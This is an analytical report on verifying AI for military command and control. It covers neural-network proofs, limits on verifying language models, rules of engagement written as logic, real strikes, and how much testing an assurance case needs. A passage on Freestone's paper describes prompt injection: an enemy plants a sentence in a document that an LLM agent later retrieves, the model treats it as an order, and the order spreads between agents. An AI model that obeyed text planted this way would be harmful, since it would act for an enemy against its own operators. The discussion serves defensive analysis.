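Suppose one planning model always gives the same plan for the same situation, and its plan is bad in 5% of situations. Another model's plans vary between runs, and 3% of runs give a bad plan. A commander with one decision to make should prefer the second model, because it is less likely to give a bad plan and the first model's repeatability does not help the people under attack when its plan is bad.

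Across a whole force, repeatability can be a disadvantage. If ten batteries use the repeatable model and face the same kind of attack, they may all fail at once, whereas the varying model's failures would probably be more scattered. Variation can also show that an answer is uncertain. If a question has one best answer and five runs split three to two, at least two of the runs are wrong, though agreement among all five would not prove them right.

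For some functions, though, repeatability is essential. A release interlock must open its circuit every time an officer withdraws authorisation, and 99% of the time would not be acceptable. But a staff that wants three different courses of action needs some variation, or it will get the same plan three times.

The error rate therefore matters most, with each error weighted by the harm it would cause. But a measured error rate is useful only if it still holds in the field, and sensitivity to small changes in input can prevent that. If a model gives a good plan for one wording of a report and a bad plan for another, its score depends on which wording the testers used. Officers will not all write like the testers, so a repeatable model that is sensitive to wording will seem as erratic to them as a random one.

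A model needs to respond to some changes in its input. Adding "not" to an order should change the response completely, and a new deadline may justify a different plan. Testers therefore need pairs of inputs that ought to produce the same decision, such as two wordings of one report, and pairs that ought to produce different decisions, such as the same track with and without a valid friendly code. If they used only the first kind, a model that ignored every change would pass.

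The Dhahran failure also depended on something that should not have mattered, the number of hours since the last restart. But the error grew steadily with time, so one measurement at eight hours was enough to predict failure at 20. Nobody has a comparable rule for LLMs. Chupilkin's extra sentence lowered one model's average by 5 points and another's by 27, and measuring the first drop would not have predicted the second.

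This is stronger support for Cummings's demand that developers be able to predict a model's errors than for her use of non-determinism as a measure of risk. Engineers can make an LLM repeatable with a modest loss of speed, and armed forces should usually do so where they may need to investigate its decisions. They would still not know how it will respond to a report it hasn't been tested on. Testers can try thousands of wordings, but showing that no small change produces a dangerous response would require a proof about the network itself.

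## Whether a learned model can itself be verified

Engineers can prove some facts about trained neural networks. A typical proof shows that the output stays within a stated bound for every input in a stated region. The region might be every case in which another aircraft approaches from directly ahead, or every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most one level of brightness per pixel.

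### A proof about two units

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. A common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call the unit active when its input is positive and inactive when it outputs zero. A very small network might take one number x, between 0 and 1, and compute:

h1 = max(0, 2x − 1)

h2 = max(0, 1 − x)

y = h1 + h2

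Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method bounds each unit separately. Unit h1 reaches its maximum of 1 when x is 1, and h2 reaches its maximum of 1 when x is 0. This gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak, because x cannot be 0 and 1 at once.

Splitting the problem into two cases solves this, because only h1 switches between active and inactive in this region. When x is at most 0.5, h1 is zero and y = 1 − x. When x is at least 0.5, y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property for every x between 0 and 1.

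With n undecided units there can be 2ⁿ cases. Ten units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so verifiers avoid splitting into cases where they can. When x is between 0 and 1, h1 never exceeds x, so y is at most x + (1 − x) = 1, and no split is needed. This shortcut replaces the network's real behaviour with a larger and simpler set of possibilities. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if everything in the larger set satisfies the property, so does the network. If something in the set violates the property, the violation may not be real, and the verifier has to tighten the set or split. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers that handle large networks usually leave some true properties unproved.

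### Collision advice for drones

The founding case for verifying learned models is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers who had to fit it into certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

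Certifiers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail on inputs between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only when other methods of settling it have failed. After splitting about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest without splitting.

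The solver proved, for all 42 networks tested, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead in the stated region. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the developers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. The solver could not prove or disprove one property. It proved another for 41 networks in about 110 hours but ran out of time on four more.

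Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, as weapon allocation is. Their solver rounded its numbers, which left a small chance of a false proof. The properties they checked concerned only single pieces of advice. Proving that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision would also require a description of how both aircraft move.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

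Researchers now compare their verifiers every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 main-track problems involving 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems, each with a proof or a counterexample. The runner-up, which settled 92%, was written largely by Claude over two months. The table shows the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

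| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Aircraft-part life estimators | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate stays in range or changes as expected | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
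| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | Label survives small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Each ACAS Xu problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and the winner needed only about two seconds for many of them.

The traffic-sign results show that a classifier can be accurate without being stable. Two of the three classifiers recognise more than 95% of German road signs, yet in 36 of 45 problems the winner found a small change that altered the label.

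The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every problem about VGG-16 but left 77 of 200 undecided for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The comparison is not quite fair, because the designers of the transformer problems had removed the easy ones. But transformers, including LLMs, also contain operations that are more complicated than the ReLU and harder to bound tightly. One lower-ranked verifier reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, and the transformer set contains few known violations that could expose a false proof.

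Verifiers are software and have bugs too. In the main track of the verifier competition, the winner gave one wrong or unsupported answer, while two other tools gave 94 and 58. An armed force that relied on a verifier would have to include it in the trusted base. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as one already can for the seL4 team's proofs.

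### Why language models are harder

Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGG-16. So far, proofs about whole language models have involved much smaller ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports what are apparently the first end-to-end proofs for a language model with 124 million parameters, the 2019 model GPT-2. The proofs show that the model's choice of next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change very slightly. In one test, 90% of the attempted proofs succeeded. But text changes a whole token at a time, which probably changes those numbers too much for a proof to cover any other sentence, even one that only swaps a word for a synonym.

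Another approach is to simplify the model first. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing one mechanism in GPT-2 with a short symbolic program and proving properties of it over 1,280 prompts. These proofs do not apply to the original GPT-2.

The range of possible inputs is also a problem. ACAS Xu takes five numbers with known limits, while an LLM in a headquarters takes whatever people write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of 20 tokens, and nobody can describe the sensible ones as a range of numbers. The sentence filters in the competition avoid this problem by using a separate language model to turn each sentence into numbers. Researchers draw a box around the numbers for one sentence and its paraphrases, and the verifier checks the whole box. The proof covers only the small filter, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

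Engineers also need a property to prove, but nobody has a formal definition of a good answer. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that even harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Users of its verifier must supply a fixed program that passes or fails each response, and the guarantee is only as good as that program. The verifier then explores the model's possible responses to one prompt, starting with the most likely. Suppose it has found passing responses with a total probability of 0.90 and failing ones with a total of 0.04. The remaining 0.06 is unchecked, so the probability of a pass is between 0.90 and 0.96.

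The method works on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in the competition, because it never has to analyze a region of inputs. Its main strength is finding rare bad responses that sampling would probably miss. With the same budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did. For a C2 model, it could bound the probability that a particular report leads to an order containing a forbidden grid reference, but each new report would need its own calculation.

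### A language model in a small world

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a way to check a series of decisions instead of a single response. The method treats the LLM as a *policy*, a rule that gives one action for each situation. Engineers first describe a small environment completely, including its possible states, the available actions, and the probability of each result. A program sends the starting state to the LLM as a prompt, receives an action, and records every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. Storm, a model checker, then calculates the probability that something bad will eventually happen.

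*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm's calculation, unlike a count of failures over many runs, covers every possible path, with only a small numerical error.

In one environment, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of which are holes. It moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five LLMs fell into a hole with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero, but it could reach only four squares and never the goal, which was at least six moves away.

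The LLMs were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and leading models would probably do much better now. The method's limits matter more than these scores. The policy must be memoryless, meaning the LLM receives only the current state and not the history behind it, so the method does not cover a planning agent that remembers earlier messages. Gross and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, so each result applies only to one combination of model, seed and prompt wording.

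The method also has to query the LLM at every state its policy can reach. The largest completed check covered 691 states and took 11 minutes. One model that wrote out its reasoning took more than four hours on the frozen lake, which has only 17 states. An air picture with ten tracks, each in one of 100 map squares with one of three labels, has about 6 × 10²⁴ states. A policy would reach only a fraction of them, but probably still far too many to check.

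Engineers could instead build a smaller model from records of an agent's past runs and check that model. Dantas and colleagues consider this feasible for LLM agents, though no study in their survey had applied this kind of probabilistic model checking to an agent's plans. The result would apply only to the recorded behaviour, and an enemy may well create situations that the records do not contain.

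### What is within reach for C2

The best candidates for verification in C2 are small networks that take measurements as inputs and have rules engineers can write in terms of those measurements. A network might estimate whether an interceptor can reach a track from the track's distance, height and speed. Engineers could probably prove that it never answers "yes" beyond the interceptor's maximum range. They could prove similar properties of networks that give drones collision advice, networks that estimate when an aircraft part will wear out, and some flight controllers. In the competition, the winner settled all 80 problems about the stability of a controller for a small drone. But the designers had used another network to approximate how the drone moves, so the proofs apply to a real drone only if that approximation is good enough.

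A classifier that finds tanks in drone video is much harder to verify in any useful sense. The property usually verified is *local robustness*, which means that every image within a stated distance of a given photograph gets the same label as the photograph. The label doesn't have to be correct. If a classifier labels a photograph of a school bus as a tank, and does the same for every image within that distance, it is locally robust at that photograph.

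The proof also covers very little of what a drone might photograph. One set of problems in the competition concerned indoor camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the winner proved that the label stayed the same in 93 of 100 cases. A drone moves much further between frames, and a tank may be muddy, half hidden or facing the other way.

Proving that the classifier recognises tanks would require a mathematical description of every image that shows one, and such a description would largely remove the need for the classifier. Researchers can widen the region a proof covers by using a second network to generate realistic images, as they did for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The winner proved 59 of 60 properties of that system. But such a proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include scenes with snow.

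Local robustness is still useful against an enemy who can make small changes to an image, but training a classifier for it can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained to be provably stable on small pictures of ten kinds of object. One classifier, trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels per pixel, labelled 83.5% of pictures correctly, and 66.0% were both correct and provably stable. Another, trained to withstand eight levels, labelled 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% were both correct and provably stable. An intelligence staff might reasonably choose a more accurate classifier without a proof and test it on photographs from the place where they expect to fight.

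## Whether commands and rules of engagement can be written as specifications

Many military orders are as hard to define mathematically as the appearance of a tank, which nobody can describe completely. The most important orders for weapons are *rules of engagement*, which set out when forces may open fire and when they must hold back. Lawyers and commanders write these rules for people, so somebody has to turn them into a specification before a model checker can prove that software obeys them or a shield can enforce them. If the specification misstates a rule, software can be proven to meet the specification and still break the rule.

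The full American standing rules of engagement are secret, according to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for military lawyers. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) provides a public example in its ten rules for an LLM that runs security at a checkpoint. Some of these could be coded almost as written, but others depend on facts that no sensor measures. The table sorts several rules, from that list and elsewhere, by the information a program would need to apply them.

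| Rule | What the program must know | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a marked area | Its position and the boundary | Navigation and a map |
| Fire only between 02:00 and 04:00 | The time | A clock |
| Do not pursue anyone outside the perimeter without authorisation | Positions, and who approved what | Navigation and a log |
| Identify a vehicle before escalating | Whose vehicle it is | Sensors, records and often a guess |
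| Use no lethal force without hostile intent | What a person is about to do | Judgement |
| Do not attack if civilian harm would be excessive | How many civilians would die, and what the target is worth | Estimates and judgement |
| Act within the commander's intent | What the commander would want now | Judgement |

### A rule about a perimeter

The pursuit rule is easy to write in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "since" to ordinary logic:

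always: pursue(x) ∧ outside(x) → (¬revoked(x) since approved(x), within 30 minutes)

In English, whenever a robot is pursuing person x outside the perimeter, an officer must have approved the pursuit of x in the last 30 minutes and not revoked that approval since. The original rule sets no time limit and leaves open whether one approval can cover several people. An officer can make these policy choices in advance, and engineers can then prove that the robot's software follows them.

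Mistakes are possible even when rules are exact, especially mistakes about time. Kekatos and colleagues warn that one action can make several facts true at once. If a monitor records those facts as occurring at successive moments, every time limit becomes longer, and no error message appears.

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2026) gives two language models' formulas for the same mission, in which a vehicle visits three places and avoids a school. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's formula lets the vehicle visit the places in any order, all within 60 units of time. Llama 4's formula fixes the order and starts a new 60-unit window at each place, so the vehicle could reach the third as late as time 180. Both formulas prohibit entering the school only until time 60, so a vehicle could satisfy Llama's formula and still drive through the school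 at time 100. Both models are old, but a tired engineer could easily make the same mistake.

### Rules that depend on judgement

The checkpoint list bars lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. In logic, this looks even simpler than the pursuit rule:

always: lethal(x) → hostile_intent(x)

The difficulty lies in deciding when hostile_intent(x) is true. The American standing rules define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, and add that "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. An engineer might try to define it by what a camera can measure:

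hostile_intent(x) = approaching(x) ∧ speed(x) > 40 km/h ∧ warnings_ignored(x) ≥ 2

A father rushing an injured child to hospital meets all three conditions if he does not understand the warnings, while a bomber who drives up slowly and stops when told to meets only one. Raising the speed threshold to 60 would spare more frightened drivers but also let more bombers through. Whoever sets the threshold is making the soldier's judgement months in advance, without seeing the road.

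A learned model could make the judgement instead. The Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022) suggests that armed forces may want algorithms to predict whether someone is holding a weapon in a hostile pose, or whether an attack would be proportionate. Engineers could then prove that the weapon fires only when the model's score exceeds 0.95. But the model would become part of the trusted base, and the proof would not show that a score of 0.95 is reliable at this checkpoint.

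Proportionality has a similar gap. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An engineer could write:

always: attack(t) → harm(t) ≤ k × advantage(t)

Planners can estimate harm roughly from the size of the blast and the number of people nearby, but there is no unit for military advantage and no agreed value for k. A commander can avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths. Drinkall describes one such limit, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, used in US practice as a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. Code can enforce a limit of ten expected deaths perfectly, but it would pass a strike expected to kill nine civilians to destroy one truck. Such a limit is more useful for deciding which strikes a senior officer must review than which are lawful.

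Commander's intent is even harder to specify, because its purpose is to guide people when the plan no longer fits. In the order "Hold the bridge until dawn so the relief column can cross", the only condition a program can check is who holds the bridge at dawn. If the column takes another road at midnight, a good lieutenant would leave, but a program with only that condition would keep defending the bridge.

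Engineers can add exceptions to rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a rule language with "unless" clauses, and with deadlines that trigger a fallback if the system misses them. The checkpoint list needs exceptions because it requires an attempt at de-escalation before any force, even against a truck whose crew is already shooting. Somebody has to think of each exception beforehand. The underlying logic is also unsettled, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) calls the formalisation of obligations and prohibitions "difficult and controversial".

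*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs cases in which an autonomous device provably cannot meet the standards people set for it, starting with contradictory goals. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people cannot obey contradictory rules either. Writing the rules in logic lets a solver find the contradiction before anyone has to apply them.

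*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is much more optimistic. It proposes turning rules of engagement, targeting directives, mission plans and even the commander's intent into executable clauses that a legal officer reviews. For some types of engagement, several designated officers would also have to approve the use of force separately, much like the two authorisations in the release interlock. This requirement is practical because the code checks who has approved and leaves the judgement to the officers. The paper also claims that the clauses would apply the commander's judgement to every engagement at machine speed. This is less convincing, because they would apply the judgement the commander made when approving them, and in the bridge example that was before the column changed its route.

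Code can therefore enforce much of the procedure around a judgement even when it cannot make the judgement. Kekatos and colleagues take this approach with their evacuation shield. Whether misuse of a medical marking amounts to perfidy, the war crime of exploiting an enemy's trust in protected status, depends on intent, so the shield blocks the flight based only on the objective facts.

### Freestone's case against commanding machines in English

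One answer to the difficulty of orders in ordinary language is to keep such language away from machines that act. Freestone (2026) argues for this in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre. He begins with evolution. Bees that share genes have little reason to deceive each other, so their signals are honest and clear. A threatened cat, by contrast, arches its back to look bigger than it is. In his account, human language evolved for dealing with both allies and rivals, so it is full of ambiguity and relies on unstated context.

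Programming languages have neither feature, since each expression has one meaning and the programmer must supply everything the computer needs. Military communication falls in between. Armies use readback, phonetic alphabets and standard formats for orders because vague orders have caused disasters, such as the charge of the Light Brigade. They have also tried to build "battle management languages" that software can interpret without ambiguity. Freestone finds that none yet works both among people and between people and machines. Some of what a commander wants never appears in the order, such as the wish to avoid casualties.

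LLMs add a security problem because they receive instructions and data together as text, whereas a conventional program keeps them separate. An enemy can plant a sentence in a document that the model will later retrieve, and the model may treat it as an instruction. Agents make this more dangerous because they act on what they read, and a malicious prompt can spread from one to the next if they write to each other.

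Freestone would restrict LLMs and agents to low-stakes work such as summarising, translating and searching databases. Outside simulations and controlled tests, agents would not issue orders or interact directly with C2 systems. They would not communicate with each other or operate a user's computer, and a person would have to approve any output that leads to external action. Models would stay frozen once deployed. They would also "back brief" their users, restating an instruction in their own words before acting, as officers do.

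Freestone's description of agents as far too unreliable for everyday errands is already becoming outdated, but his main argument does not depend on it. He expects language to remain ambiguous even as models improve. Even a perfect reader cannot tell whether "secure the village" means searching every house or guarding the road, unless the context makes it clear. Human officers have the same problem, but they can ask, and a court martial can hold them responsible. He therefore thinks that matching the reliability of human communication would not be enough.

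One of his restrictions goes further than his argument supports. He wants humans to write the army's code so that other humans can audit it, but a proof of correctness is just as valid if an LLM wrote the program.

### Free text and its translation

The main objection to writing commands and rules of engagement as specifications is that military information arrives as free text, and fixed rules are difficult to extend to every case. Hybrid designs are a response to this problem. Requiring everyone to fill in structured forms would leave a medic with three casualties doing the translation that the software was meant to do. Freestone accepts that structured prompts reduce flexibility and recommends them only where they are practical.

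The two positions are closer than they look. Kekatos and colleagues do not ask anyone to trust the LLM's reading of a message. They also point out that a shield is useful to a force that wants its agents only to advise, since an agent that can open a channel for releasing records does more than advise. The strict permissions Freestone demands also need some mechanism like a shield.

Rules of engagement are better suited than battlefield messages to machine translation into specifications, because lawyers have time to check the result. Recent studies have had mixed results. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that LLMs given only a few examples translated requirements with useful accuracy, especially when a requirement had a clear trigger, response and time limit. The LLMs did worse on a requirement that only the person who started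 a call may talk while others may only listen, and often left out one half of it. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which drew on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, found that LLMs picked out individual facts well but struggled to combine them in the right logical and temporal order.

Here too, some errors produce no warning. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes rules that an LLM turned into code. Three of the translations were wrong but ran and looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the errors only while preparing the paper. One contained a check that was always true, so it could never detect a violation. The researchers also found that a built-in distance function ignored height, so it gave a distance of zero metres between a point on the ground and another 400 kilometres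 above it. A rule that used this function to limit a weapon to targets within two kilometres would permit a shot at an aircraft ten kilometres overhead.

Translators also have to decide which unstated assumptions to add to a rule. Suppose a rule forbids strikes on schools and a report describes a building as a kindergarten. A solver will not apply the rule unless somebody has specified that kindergartens are schools. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that in legal reasoning, LLMs reached more of the expected answers by relying on unstated assumptions, while solvers missed conclusions that needed those assumptions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that some sentences have no single right translation because they are ambiguous.

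In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) describe a way to catch some of the errors an LLM makes when it translates rules into logic. The LLM writes a rule in logic, translates the logic into English, and then translates that English back into logic. A formal tool checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tested this on Texas transport and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with a repair step for rules that failed. Rules that still failed showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A legal officer could use the check to decide which clauses to read most carefully, but it would not catch a misreading that the LLM makes every time, such as treating a kindergarten as something other than a school.

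### Failures that correct code would not have prevented

The two Patriot shootdowns in 2003 illustrate different faults in a specification. The Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile because they were too broad. Narrower criteria would have excluded it, but might have missed a real missile with an unusual flight path. Engineers could have found the overlap before the war by testing the criteria against recordings of friendly aircraft returning to base and counting the matches. In the F-18 incident, the launch logic worked as designed, but its specification did not provide for an officer who wanted launchers ready without having them fire.

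On 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz at the time. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had accurately tracked the airliner, which was climbing along a civil air route and returning a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending, and associated it with a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty attributed this to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so an officer had to compare successive readings on a smaller screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

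A proof that Aegis tracked aircraft correctly would not have changed the outcome. A rigid rule might not have helped either, because the airliner approached fast and did not answer repeated warnings, which meets the checkpoint definition of hostile intent. A runtime monitor could have compared the crew's reports with the ship's data and warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing. A warning would suit this case better than an absolute block on firing, because an attacking pilot could imitate an airliner.

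Less is certain about the American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible. It concluded that they had relied on inadequately verified intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site and had acted recklessly (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and its reported findings do not mention AI.

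In October the Pentagon still had not released its report and said the investigation was ongoing. The findings are known only through officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They said the targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that an analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). They also said some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence (Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

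Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the officials also said nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. It also reports that, according to people familiar with the review, Maven had helped cut target preparation from hours to minutes. These accounts do not establish that an AI system chose the school as a target or that a language model contributed to the error.

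If the officials' account is right, a shield with a rule against striking schools would have allowed the strike, because its data would have described a military site. A cruder rule might have stopped it by forbidding any strike unless an analyst had checked the site against recent imagery and recorded the date. Code can enforce that rule without recognising a school. The rule would also have slowed the opening of the campaign, and a commander might resist it for that reason.

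### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

A wider dispute in AI safety concerns the same problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers prove powerful AI systems safe using three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The world model may include uncertainty, so the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

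A specification for a bombing planner might be that no bomb may have more than a one-in-1,000 chance of endangering a school. Suppose tests indicate that 99.9% of bombs land within 60 metres of the aim point, and that fragments are dangerous up to 200 metres from the impact. With those figures as the world model, a verifier could prove that the planner meets the specification by proving that it always chooses aim points at least 260 metres from every school on the map.

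Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world, because a proof concerns symbols and the real world is too complicated to describe completely or measure precisely. The bombing proof fails if an enemy jams the bombs' guidance and makes them less accurate, or if a school is missing from the map, as the one in Minab apparently was from the targeting database.

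Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a model need not be complete if it errs on the safe side. For example, the planner could keep 500 metres away to allow for jamming. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system has saved pilots using a world model that contains little more than terrain and the aircraft's own motion. But the small g-limit overshoots in the X-62A guardrail tests support Dickson even in this favourable setting. A wider margin would probably have prevented those overshoots, but a larger distance margin cannot make up for a school missing from the planner's map.

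Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would do much to overcome these limits in time. He was too pessimistic about the proofs, since agents can now prove thousands of lemmas without human help. Verification therefore takes less human work, but a targeting staff cannot learn from a proof who is inside a building. Kekatos and colleagues accordingly exclude from their guarantee any changes in the world that their software cannot observe.

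## What evidence would justify fielding a hybrid system

A proof leaves out whatever the software cannot observe, so an armed force needs other evidence before fielding a hybrid system. Proofs, tests and service records can each support part of the decision. An assurance case shows how these parts fit together, so a reviewer can look for the weakest one.

Suppose an LLM agent at a divisional headquarters reads requests from units and drafts taskings that each give a surveillance or supply drone a route and a time. Artillery fire closes parts of the airspace at short notice, and a shared map records the closures. A shield compares every route with the map and blocks any that would enter a closed area. An officer reviews the remaining drafts.

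### A case for the tasking agent

The agent drafts 100 taskings a day, and the commander will accept about one flight a month into a closed area. The top claim is therefore that, over the next six months and in this division's airspace, no more than three drafts in 10,000 will pass the shield and send a drone into a closed area. The table breaks this claim into smaller ones and adds one about usefulness, because if the shield blocked every draft, the agent would be safe but useless.

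| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every tasking goes through the shield | Proof that the agent has no other connection to the drones | Somebody adds a radio link later |
| The shield blocks every route into an area that the map shows as closed | Proof of the shield's code | A hardware fault |
| The map shows closures in time | Tests with late and missing updates, and a monitor on the map's age | A battery opens fire before reporting it |
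| The agent rarely drafts a route into a closed area | Tests of complete runs | A new model, or a new kind of request |
| Officers can use most of the drafts | Trials alongside a staff working unaided | The trial requests are easier than real ones |
| The other claims stay true in service | Monitoring, and an expiry date for each piece of evidence | The agent's behaviour changes too slowly for anyone to notice |

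A drone receives a forbidden route only if the agent drafts one and the shield lets it through, so the rate of dangerous taskings is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that the shield misses. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the shield misses a forbidden route only when the map is missing the closure. If the agent errs in 3% of drafts and the shield misses 1% of those errors, 0.03% of drafts become dangerous taskings, which just meets the top claim.

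The case does not rely on the officer's review to catch errors. An officer who checks routes against the same map the system used will miss the same closures, and testers would have to measure how many other errors officers catch before relying on the review.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

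| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this would allow at 100 taskings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.75% | Five a week |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | One a month |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | One in almost three years |

The evacuation shield had no violations in 400 simulated missions, which supports a violation rate below 0.75%, but only for missions like those in the simulation. The tasking agent's top claim needs 10,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 10,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.047%, which is too high to support the claim. If engineers then corrected the fault, the testers would have to restart the count because the system would have changed.

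These numbers soon become impractical for software that people's lives depend on directly. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

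Fielding a system and correcting bugs as they appear can remove common faults quickly, but it is a very slow way to find rare ones. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs after one correction and on 0.08% after six. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

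Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that such tests can rarely demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

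The tasking agent has a much easier target, and its slow pace also helps. A flight-control program may process ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up within hours. An agent that drafts 100 taskings a day can fail on a far larger share of them without failing more often per hour. If each draft took a minute, 100 copies of the agent could produce 10,000 drafts in under two hours, and a simple program could check each route against the simulation's true closures.

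Judging whether a tasking is sensible takes much longer. An officer who spent two minutes on each draft would need 333 hours for 10,000 drafts, and about five working years for 300,000. Another LLM could mark the drafts, but Richard and colleagues advise against relying on one for certification. In a benchmark they cite, no LLM judge performed well on every type of task. In other studies, judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the marking criteria without changing the meaning. These studies also found that altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise false positives by up to 90%.

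The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the system will operate. Ten thousand variations on ten requests could all miss a fault that an eleventh request would expose. Testers should therefore report both the number of runs and the number of different situations they tried.

### When the agent and the shield fail together

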